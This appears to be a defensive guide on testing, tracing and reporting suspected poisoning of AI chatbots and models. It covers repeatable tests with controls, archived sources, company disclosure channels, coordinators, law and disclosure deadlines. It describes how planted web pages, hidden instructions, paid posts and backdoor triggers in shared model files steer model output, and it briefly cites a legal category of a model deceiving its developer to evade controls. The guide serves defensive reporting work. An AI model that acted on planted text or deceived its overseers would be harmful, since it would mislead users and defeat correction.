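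To test a suspected backdoor, the tester leaves search off and runs the same prompt with the suspected trigger, then with equally odd phrases in its place. If only the suspected trigger produces the bad behaviour, it is real, although this doesn't show how it got into the model.

### Finding the text and its date

The tester next searches for the claim's most distinctive details, such as an unusual number or a made-up name. Liu and colleagues put such details in their articles so that they could recognise them in answers. The search should cover comments and small edits as well as whole pages, since the simulated Reddit attacks needed only a sentence.

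A page can only have caused an answer if it was online before the answer was given. Archived copies and edit histories are better evidence of when it went online than the date printed on the page, which its owner can change. The gap may be very short. Most of the services that cited Liu and colleagues' articles took between a day and more than five days to do so, but in a separate test one service cited a new post within an hour. A page that search engines haven't indexed is unlikely to be the cause. Guerra and colleagues put 15 of their pages on new sites without submitting them to a search engine, and none appeared in any answer.

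The page a chatbot cites may not be where the claim began. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. According to NPR, pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. In another case, NewsGuard traced a false claim about a petition in Taiwan to a December 2025 article that Copilot had cited. The article's site belonged to a network of 13 fake news sites that the French government had identified.

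The tester should also check the page's source code for hidden instructions, such as text in the background colour telling an AI model to recommend a product. Security teams call this prompt injection, but a planted lie can work without it. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test by Lasso Security in which a false medical claim on a normal-looking website, with no hidden code or instructions, entered chatbots' answers up to 98% of the time. That figure is Lasso's own and describes its most successful cases.

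The tester can write to the publisher to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. A publisher who confused two products may well correct the page. Identical wording that appears on several unrelated sites on the same day is harder to explain as a mistake.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a volunteer notices a chatbot saying that the Tarnwick kettle, an obscure product, has been recalled. There was no recall, but a recent blog post says there was. The volunteer writes five neutral versions of the question "Has the Tarnwick kettle been recalled?" and asks each in ten fresh sessions. An answer counts as a hit if it says the recall happened.

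For the controls, the volunteer asks the same question ten times about each of five equally obscure kettles. None has been recalled, and no page describes any of them as recalled. The volunteer then repeats the 50 Tarnwick runs with search off.

| Test | Hits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick kettle, search on | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| Control kettles, search on | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
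| Tarnwick kettle, search off | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3% to 19% |

The last column is the Wilson interval, which Liu and colleagues also use. It gives a range of plausible values for the rate the volunteer would find with an unlimited number of runs. If many people repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

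Here p is the share of hits, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.68 and n = 50, the formula gives 0.667 ± 0.125, or about 54% to 79%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. With 3 hits in 50 runs, its lower limit is below zero.

The Tarnwick interval with search on lies far above the other two. The control kettles are just as obscure, so the model's tendency to invent recalls can't explain the difference. Turning search off lowers the rate to about that of the controls, which suggests that retrieval is the cause. Running the controls with search off too would make the comparison fairer. A small effect of training remains possible, because the true rate without search could be as high as 19%.

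The company running the chatbot is therefore responsible for how its system found and used the page, and the blog's owner is responsible for the page itself. If the company buys its search results from another firm, that firm may also need to act. Google's spam policies could apply, since they now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

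These numbers don't show that anyone planted the claim. They would look the same if the blogger had honestly confused two kettles.

If the volunteer had stopped after five runs with three hits, the rate would have been 60%, with an interval of 23% to 88%. That would have shown that the answer could recur, but left its frequency very uncertain. Five control runs with no hits would have had an interval of 0% to 43%, which overlaps the first interval. The volunteer also couldn't have shown that the claim met the 50% reproducibility OpenAI requires for some reports, whereas the interval for 34 hits in 50 runs is entirely above 50%.

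Fifty runs won't always be enough. Ten hits in 50 would give an interval of 11% to 33%, which overlaps the controls' interval, so the result would be inconclusive. Weak effects are likely on subjects that many people have written about. Once a service had started citing Liu and colleagues' articles, it cited them in 63% of later answers about a made-up concept but only 19% of later answers on a matter of opinion that others had already discussed.

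The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the true rate stays the same. But the rate may differ between the five wordings, and a search index can change overnight. The volunteer should report the hits for each wording and repeat some of the runs on another day. Guerra and colleagues sent batches of 40 questions an hour apart when ChatGPT limited their free accounts. At that pace, the volunteer's 150 runs would take an afternoon.

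### How strong is the evidence?

A report is easier to judge if it says how far the testing got. A simple scale has four grades:

1. Odd output: someone has saved a strange answer, with the question, the date and the name of the model.
2. Repeatable effect: the answer recurs in fresh sessions with neutral wording, clearly more often than the controls.
3. Traced source: a page, dataset entry or model file contains the same distinctive claim and was available before the answer appeared.
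4. Demonstrated cause: adding or removing the suspect material changes the answer while everything else stays the same.

The kettle numbers alone make a grade 2 case. The blog post raises it to grade 3 once the volunteer confirms the post's date. The case is stronger still if the answers repeat a detail found only in that post.

Liu and colleagues controlled the articles, so they could show that the articles caused the change in answers. Their made-up details appeared in answers only after publication. When they deleted the articles after 11 days, citations fell, but the chatbot Doubao was still citing one of the deleted subjects four days later. An answer that stays the same on the day a page disappears may therefore still depend on that page.

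An outsider can get close to grade 4 without posting anything. The volunteer copies the text of the pages the chatbot cited, pastes it into a new conversation with search off, and asks the question. The volunteer then repeats the test with only the false sentence removed. The pages have to stay in the same order, because Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. If the false answer appears only when the sentence is included, then the sentence can produce that answer, though the live product may handle the page differently. If a page also contains hidden instructions, the volunteer can delete them and keep the visible claim to find out which was responsible.

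When the claim is in the model's weights, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without the suspect documents. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, so most outside reports about training data will stop at grade 2 or a tentative grade 3.

### Why intent usually stays unproven

Even showing that a text caused a model's output doesn't show why someone published it. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from propaganda that chatbots pick up by accident after it has spread widely online. Such propaganda may be deliberately false, but it is meant for human readers.

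Liu and colleagues could prove intent in one case because they had paid for the posts themselves. They gave a marketing firm $14 to promote a fictitious research topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five sites. Doubao cited one of them within the hour and repeated the made-up details. An outsider would have seen only the answer and a link to the post. Neither shows who paid, who owns the account or what they wanted. The accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which is suspicious. Near-identical posts published minutes apart are also suspicious. But ordinary marketing can look much the same, and Liu and colleagues recommend using such signs only to decide which sources to review first.

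A company can act on a report without knowing why someone published the false claim. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its search summaries had answered wrongly, Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. A false answer is worth fixing whether it came from a propagandist or a careless blogger, so the person reporting it can say that they have traced the source but don't know the intent.

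## Choosing where to send the report

A report of suspected poisoning should go first to whoever can remove the cause, such as the owner of a planted page, the site hosting a poisoned model file, or the developer of a closed model.

The company that makes a model can act on a report of poisoning, but it may not accept one. Most AI companies that take reports from outsiders wrote their rules for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data, and those rules may not cover a chatbot that repeats a planted lie. Coordinators and incident databases accept more kinds of report but can't repair a model.

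### How many AI companies take reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI companies, which they took from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web and any security.txt file, a short text file in which a website's owner says where to send security reports. They found 168 policies and recorded which AI problems each one covered or excluded.

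The study found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran unpaid disclosure programmes and 8% only gave a contact. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies.

Someone reporting a problem with a well-known chatbot is more likely to find a channel than these averages suggest. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI problems and only 8% had no channel. Data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% offering no channel. This is a problem for reporting poisoning because other companies use these platforms to prepare data and train models.

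Data poisoning came up only seven times in these policies, six times as in scope and once as excluded. So few mentions among 264 companies mostly show that few have considered the question, not that they welcome such reports. Companies were much less willing to take reports about what a model says. They accepted reports of harmful or insecure output 10 times and excluded them 12 times, and they accepted reports of hallucinations once and excluded them six times.

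These categories overlap. A chatbot repeating a planted lie could be classed as poisoning, hallucination or harmful output, depending on how the report describes it. Someone who has traced the answer to a planted page should therefore mention the page first. If the only evidence is a strange answer, the reporter can't honestly call it poisoning, and many companies will treat it as a hallucination.

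Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five said such problems can't be reproduced reliably. Repeated runs and control questions help answer the objection about reproducibility. Two companies argued that they couldn't patch the problem, and that argument is harder to answer when the poison is in a model's weights.

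The largest group, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but hadn't updated their rules to cover AI. These companies may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules, yet it fixed a flaw that let hidden instructions run commands on a user's computer. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added a standard list of AI risks to their submission forms. The list comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and includes data and model poisoning. A reporter can select that category even if the company's policy doesn't mention it, though the company may reject the report.

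Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise, not how they respond to reports, but they describe one discouraging earlier case. A research team told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

### The rules at the largest companies

Google has had the most explicit rule about poisoning. Google (2023) accepted reports of manipulated training data, but only if the model's output "is used to change the state of a victim's account or data". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* applied the same condition to backdoors and required that Google own and operate the model. A backdoor that made an email assistant delete messages would have qualified, but one that made it praise a particular company would not, even if many people saw the praise.

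The same rules give an example about fake reviews on Google Maps. A technique for getting large numbers of them past the site's defences could earn a reward, but a report that one particular business probably has fake reviews could not. By the same reasoning, Google's bounty team would be more interested in a weakness that lets planted text through than in a list of planted pages. A volunteer who has found only the pages should send them to the team that handles search spam.

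In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what the programme covers, and training data no longer has its own entry. Two of the listed categories could still include poisoning: attacks that modify a victim's account or data, which is close to the old condition, and persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. The second seems to suit an attack that plants false information in one person's assistant better than a web page that misleads everybody.

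The programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), prompt injections and alignment issues. Google argues that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with content problems, and asks people to report them through each product's feedback tools. The Tarnwick kettle report would go through those tools. SecurityWeek notes that such a report should include the model and the context.

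A separate Google programme covers the company's open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reported that Google had paused the programme until 2027 because it was receiving too many automated submissions, most of them invalid. The pause doesn't affect supply-chain reports, so an outsider can still report a way for an attacker to tamper with one of these projects. Flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to the AI programme instead.

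OpenAI used to exclude almost all model problems from its bounty. Piao and colleagues report that the company argued these were not standalone flaws it could fix directly. In March 2026, it launched a second, public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). None of its categories mentions poisoning, but some retrieval poisoning fits under prompt injection. The programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or sending email) and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

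That threshold doesn't apply to other flaws. OpenAI considers these case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a planted page probably has a better chance under this wording than a report of poisoned weights, because blocking a page is a discrete step and retraining a model is a large project. The reporter can help by naming the exact page or domain to block. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong bounty of the two won't necessarily be rejected.

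OpenAI's Report Content form is the place to report a wrong answer that leads to no obvious harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the form as a way for ordinary users to give feedback when their experience doesn't match the company's policies.

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 are clearer. They cover only infrastructure and code, and exclude anything about the model's content and responses, including hallucinations. Safety issues go to a separate email address, "modelbugbounty", with enough detail for Anthropic to replicate the problem. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives Claude users another address, "usersafety", for safety issues and similar concerns. Suspected poisoning could reasonably go to either address. A way to break into the systems that store training data is an infrastructure flaw and belongs in the bounty program, which takes reports through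 the form listed in Anthropic's security.txt file.

Anthropic's bounty rules also affect who else should receive a report. The company asks researchers not to tell a third party about a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may, but says it will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Someone who finds the same problem in Claude and Gemini can therefore tell both developers, but should ask Anthropic before sending details about Claude to a coordinator or database.

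Microsoft lists data poisoning in the classification it publishes for sorting reports of AI security problems. Digital Watch's *Microsoft expands rewards for reporting AI vulnerabilities* says that this classification covers poisoning during training. The classification's "inference manipulation" category is for flaws that let an attacker change individual responses without modifying the model, which fits retrieval poisoning. In late 2024, Microsoft's Copilot bounty also offered rewards for "model manipulation", the natural heading for poisoned weights.

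The Copilot bounty covers only technical vulnerabilities, so a report that a chatbot quoted a misleading blog post may not qualify. Microsoft's sorting reference also deals only with malicious behaviour, and outsiders can rarely prove that anyone acted maliciously. They can avoid this problem by showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness, without claiming that one already has.

Piao and colleagues call nine companies active supporters of AI reports, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Meta's policy excludes problems that can't be reproduced consistently. Meta has also given users of its open-weight Llama models a form for reporting risky output, separate from its bug bounty. The Chinese developer Huawei had a disclosure policy that didn't mention AI flaws. Outsiders can still send Huawei a report about a model, but they have no guidance on what the company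 accepts.

These rules change often, so they are worth checking on the day of sending. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, and OpenAI's safety bounty came later. For a company such as xAI or DeepSeek, an outsider can look in the same places as the Edinburgh researchers, starting with the security.txt file. Developers of open-weight models often have public discussion pages too. Those pages are suitable for asking who handles security, but not for publishing a working trigger, because anyone can read them, including the attacker.

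Many products run on another company's model, so it is harder to know whom to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that the companies selling these products either forward reports to the model's developer or say which model they use. Until they do, an outsider can try the same question in the developer's chatbot or API. If the problem appears there too, the report should go to both the developer and the company that sells the product. If it appears only in the product, the cause is probably the product's documents, search system or extra training, and the report should go to the company that sells it.

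### People who run the sources

Anyone can report a model or dataset on Hugging Face from its page. For a suspected backdoor, the site's security team is a better choice than the file's public discussion, because the uploader may be the attacker. According to Piao and colleagues, the company invites reports of new kinds of threat as well as the flaws it lists. Hugging Face can disable a file quickly but can't recall downloaded copies, so a poisoned version of a popular model is also worth reporting to the developer of the original, who can warn users.

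The maintainer of an open dataset can remove bad entries and publish a corrected version. A report to the maintainer is probably the most useful one an outsider can make about training data, because it can give the exact dataset version, entry numbers and text. The maintainer can check these without access to any company's model. But a correction only protects models trained on the new version, so developers known to have used the old one also need to know about the bad entries.

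Common Crawl can do less about poisoned pages than the people who filter its data for training, because it doesn't vouch for the pages it copies and developers have already downloaded its past archives. Hugging Face, for example, used a list of blocked addresses to keep unwanted sites out of FineWeb, a large dataset it made from Common Crawl. Such a team can use a well-documented list of domains belonging to a fake news network, but a single doubtful page probably isn't worth its time.

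Outsiders can often fix Wikipedia themselves by removing a false sentence, explaining why on the article's discussion page and letting other editors check the change. Quick removal matters because developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which keep any false sentence that was online when they were taken. If one network has added links across many articles, outsiders should report it on the noticeboards where experienced editors deal with spam and unreliable sources. Administrators can block links to a domain in all of Wikipedia's language editions at once.

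Forum moderators can delete a planted comment, but the forum's rules may not forbid such comments, as Reddit's response to r/poison showed. In that case, it is better to send the report to the companies whose search tools repeat the claim.

Reporting a page to a search engine is useful when several chatbots rely on its index. Google lets anyone report spam in its search results, and a page that drops out of the index may disappear from the answers of every product that uses it. A spam report about a sincere but mistaken blogger has little chance of success, because a false page isn't necessarily spam. An email to the blogger may fix the problem the same day.

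### Coordinators and databases

Some organisations take reports about any company's AI system. Longpre and colleagues compared eight of them with four channels run by AI developers: Anthropic's vulnerability form, Google's AI programme, and OpenAI's bounty and content forms. They recorded what each of the 12 reporting systems accepts, the questions on its form and what happens to a report afterwards. They also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including AI companies, coordinators and universities.

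In a study of 12 reporting systems, the demands on reporters varied widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, and nine had a route to public disclosure.

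The eight systems that aren't tied to one AI developer compare as follows.

| System | Problems it accepts | Anonymous reports | Works with other organisations | Public disclosure | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | Yes | No | 15 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | Yes | 6 |
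| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |

In this table, an incident has already caused harm or broken a policy, while a hazard or vulnerability is a condition that could lead to an incident. The distinction matters because most poisoning that volunteers find early will not yet have hurt anyone. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has an incident form, but it suits an organisation under attack much better than a volunteer who has found a backdoored model that has not harmed anyone.

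For that volunteer, CERT/CC is usually the strongest choice after the developer or host. It is based at Carnegie Mellon University and has decades of experience getting several companies to deal with one flaw. It can find the right contact at a company that ignores strangers, and it can keep the reporter's name out of the discussion. It prefers people to try the company first. CERT/CC is a good place to report a trigger that makes a coding model write unsafe programs, but not a false claim about a kettle, because the report has to describe a vulnerability.

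The databases create a record that others can search, which may reveal that several isolated reports describe the same campaign. AIID collects reports of harms that are already public, usually from news stories, while AVID accepts cases that people submit themselves. Neither can correct an answer or make a company respond. An entry in a public database also alerts the attacker, so it is a poor first step if the backdoor still works.

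MITRE, a non-profit organisation, is a good place to report a well-documented attack because its ATLAS catalogue of attack methods includes poisoning training data. The 15 required fields alone would be hard to fill in for someone who has seen only one odd answer.

Longpre and colleagues collected the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have probably changed since. They also had a reason to look for gaps, because they were building their own form, FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several recipients. But their central complaint is easy to check by opening two or three of the forms. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

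Researchers have found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. An outsider who finds a planted page in the answers of three chatbots should therefore assume that telling one company won't alert the other two.

Suspected child sexual abuse material should be handled separately. An outsider searching an image dataset could come across it, as the LAION case showed, and possessing or sending it can be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only AIID gave guidance on this. An outsider who finds such material should not copy it or attach it to any report, and should contact an official hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

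### Government authorities

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. The public has fewer ways to report, and most poisoning that an outsider could find would not meet the legal definitions of a serious incident.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Poisoning counts only if it has one of these effects. A backdoor found before it has done any damage does not meet the definition, but a poisoned recruitment system that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could.

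Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to report serious incidents. But Article 85 lets any person complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, even if no incident has occurred. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning, so evidence that a provider had no such protection could support a complaint. The high-risk rules take effect in stages, so the complainant has to check that they already apply to the system.

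Chatbots usually come under a different part of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and companies that build products on those models have a formal right to complain to it. Ordinary users can write to the office but don't have that right.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news stories and incident databases, so an entry in a public database could reach them too. In 2025 xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code.

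California is more open to the public but has a narrower definition. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system through which both developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
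- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Poisoning isn't on the list. An attacker who poisons training data has arguably modified the weights without permission, but the law would still require a death or injury. The model that Katie Paxton-Fear taught to write insecure code would not qualify, nor would any of the Pravda answers. Reporting such cases to the state is unlikely to get the model fixed, and waiting for a reply may delay a fix.

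Other authorities deal with the fraud or manipulation behind the poisoning, whether or not the model is fixed. If a chatbot recommends a fake investment firm because of planted pages, a consumer protection agency can act against the people running the scam. In the United States, anyone can report fraud to the Federal Trade Commission. Some countries also have agencies that investigate foreign propaganda, such as France's Viginum. These agencies can connect websites and accounts in ways that a volunteer can't, but they can't directly control an AI company's answers.

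### Choosing a first and second recipient

Two recipients are enough for most reports. The first should be able to repair the affected product or file. The second should be able to remove the source, protect other users or step in if the first doesn't respond. Sending the same message to ten organisations creates work for all of them, and each may assume another is dealing with it.

In the kettle example, the first report goes to the company running the chatbot, through its feedback tool, and the second goes to the blogger. CERT/CC and the authorities don't need a report, because nobody has found a security flaw or suffered serious harm. If the blogger never replies and ten similar posts appear on other sites, the search engine's spam team becomes a better second recipient.

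A volunteer might instead find a phrase that makes a popular model file on Hugging Face write code that leaks passwords. The volunteer should first tell the site's security team, which can stop further downloads. If the file is a copy that someone else altered, the original model's developer should be told next. If software companies have already built the file into their products, CERT/CC can contact all of them, which would be very hard for one volunteer to do.

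Reporters have the fewest options when the poisoned weights are in a closed model, because the report has to go to the developer first. If the reporter has found a repeatable trigger with a security effect, the report can go to the developer's bug bounty, and CERT/CC is a sensible fallback if the developer doesn't answer. If the reporter has found only a pattern of biased answers, the report should go to the developer's safety address or feedback form, and a public database may be the only other place that will take it.

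| Finding | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer that depends on web search | The chatbot company's feedback tool | The page's owner, or the search engine if the page is spam |
| A page that hijacks an agent or changes a user's data | The company's bug bounty | Developers of other affected agents |
| The same planted page in several companies' answers | Each chatbot company | The page's host or the search engine |
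| A biased or false answer that persists without search | The developer's safety address or feedback form | AVID, or AIID if the harm is already public |
| A trigger with a security effect in a closed model | The developer's bug bounty | CERT/CC |
| A trigger in a shared model file | The hosting site's security team | The original model's developer, or CERT/CC if many products use the file |
| Planted entries in an open dataset | The dataset's maintainer | Developers known to have trained on it |
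| Planted text or links on Wikipedia | The article's editors | The spam or sources noticeboard |
| A network of fake sites with no known effect on a model | The search engine's spam team | Teams that filter web data for training |
| A problem in a product built on another company's model | The company selling the product | The model's developer |
| Poisoning that has caused death, injury or serious damage | The company whose product is affected | The authority responsible for the product, or California's Office of Emergency Services if SB 53 applies |
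| Suspected child sexual abuse material in a dataset | An official hotline | Nobody else, unless the hotline advises it |

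## Writing the report and deciding when to publish

A recipient usually has to reproduce a problem before fixing it. A chatbot can answer the same question differently in the app and the API, or on different days, so reproducing the problem depends on details users rarely write down. A good report includes enough of these details for the recipient to repeat the test without asking for more information.

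### What to put in the report

Reporters often fail to identify the model precisely enough. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to include the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. "Claude", for example, covers several model families, each with its own versions and modes, and people use them through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details, so the reporter has to add them to the description.

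The standard flaw report proposed by Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, also includes the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. If the flaw is in a model's output, they want a figure for how often the bad output appears. For suspected poisoning, a useful report contains:

- the product, model and version, and whether web search and memory were on
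- the access route: app, website, API or another company's product
- the date and time of the runs, the country and the language
- the exact prompts, the number of runs and hits for each wording, and the definition of a hit
- the results of the control questions and of the runs with search off
- the correct answer, with evidence for it
- the suspected source, with an archived copy and the earliest date it was online
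- other models that give the same answer, and any that don't
- who else knows, what is already public and when the reporter plans to publish

The last item is easy to forget. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that it is critical for deciding what to deal with first, but of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about it.

Developers also wanted a better way to identify the session where the problem occurred. A link to the conversation or the conversation ID may let the company find its own record of the pages the chatbot retrieved.

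Reporters should keep what they observed separate from what they suspect. For example, they can observe that an answer persists with search off, but they are guessing if they say the training data contains a particular page. Some of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that an outsider could tell whether training data had caused a flaw, especially in a closed model.

When describing severity, the reporter should give the effect on one user and the likely number of users separately, because a slightly biased answer may do little harm to one person but a lot if millions of people get it.

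### Filling in FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, the open-source form that Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026, covers most of this list. The reporter starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form stops the normal submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine whether the form classifies the case as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

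The question about bad intent suits poisoning because the reporter can answer yes without proving that anyone planted anything. In the Tarnwick kettle example, nobody has been harmed, but a competitor could use the same method to damage a product's reputation, so the case would probably count as a vulnerability.

Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A full report can have up to 30 fields, but the reporter sees only those relevant to their earlier answers. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical results, evidence files and plans for publication. Anyone reporting poisoning should fill these in, because a report with only the required fields could leave out the number of runs and the suspected source.

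The finished report is a JSON or JSON-LD file that other organisations' software can read. JSON is a common format for structured data, and JSON-LD also links the named model to information such as its developer's website. The software can convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and some databases use, so nobody has to retype it.

Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, and by default FLARE-AI doesn't store it. They can also send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. This would save a lot of work for someone who has found the same planted page in three chatbots' answers. But a report containing a working trigger shouldn't go to a public database at the same time as it goes to the developer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place could attract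 attackers.

Forty-nine experts helped shape the form between June and August 2025. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail, so the form has few required fields and many optional ones. The advice also led to smaller changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model and a space to explain each uploaded file.

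There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The early trials mostly show that experienced researchers could point out what was confusing, which is useful but weak evidence of how a first-time volunteer would manage. The researchers were also mainly from North America and Europe.

The biggest gap for poisoning is flaws that spread through shared training data, which Longpre and colleagues left for future work. FLARE-AI can suggest the developer of a model that the reporter names. If a poisoned dataset was used to train five models and the reporter knows about only one, the reporter still has to find the other four.

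### A model report

The kettle experiment fits into about 150 words. ExampleChat and the details below are invented.

> ExampleChat tells users that the Tarnwick kettle has been recalled, but the manufacturer confirms that there was no recall. I tested ExampleChat 3 on the free website, in English, from Leeds, UK, on 9 November 2026, with search on and memory off. I asked "Has the Tarnwick kettle been recalled?" in five neutral wordings, with ten new sessions for each, and 34 of the 50 answers (68%) were yes. The same question about five equally obscure kettles produced 3 false recalls in 50 runs, and the Tarnwick question with search off produced 4 in 50. I suspect the source is a blog post that 29 of the 34 answers cite. Its earliest archived copy dates from 21 October. I don't know whether the blogger lied or made a mistake, or whether other chatbots repeat the claim. I emailed the blogger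 on 10 November and have published nothing. Please stop ExampleChat from using this post to answer recall questions. I have attached all 150 answers, the prompts, the number of false recalls for each wording, and the archived post with its address.

The report starts with the error, so whoever opens it knows which team should deal with it. The request is for one specific step the company can take without retraining anything. The problem, the source and the request matter most if the feedback box is too small for the whole report.

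A report about a shared model file would give the file's name, uploader and digital fingerprint instead of the blog post. It would also include the settings that control how the model chooses words, because a backdoor that works at one setting may fail at another. The reporter should send the trigger only through a private channel.

### Deadlines for software flaws

In software security, coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline, after which the flaw becomes public even if the company hasn't fixed it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the initial report. In its guide for reporters, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the company and says it allows some negotiation.

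Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. It last updated this policy in July 2025.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| If the company fixes the flaw in time | No separate rule | Details 30 days after the fix |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | Probably earlier | 7 days |
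| Extra time | Negotiable, and longer for hard changes such as a new technical standard | Up to 14 days, if the company commits to a fix by then |
| Early public notice | None as a rule | Within a week, without technical details |

Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting companies decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, while attackers were regularly finding the same flaws. By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that were fixed or still open, and only 95 had become public without a fix. One company responded 40% faster over seven years.

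These are Project Zero's own figures, and other things may have changed at that company over seven years. A volunteer has much less influence than a team at Google. Still, a date gives the recipient a reason to reply, and Project Zero encourages other researchers to set one.

The early public notice is newer, and Willis (2025) announced it as a trial to deal with delays in the supply chain. A chip maker may fix a flaw promptly, but phone users remain exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update and the users install it. Companies between the chip maker and the users can learn from an early notice that a fix is needed, while the notice reveals very little to attackers.

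### Why poisoning is different

Researchers set disclosure deadlines for software on the assumption that the company can release a fix and users can install it. There is no equivalent update for downloaded copies of a poisoned dataset or model file. Project Zero waits 30 days before publishing details to give users time to update. With a poisoned file, the same wait would protect only people who had heard about the problem and replaced their copy.

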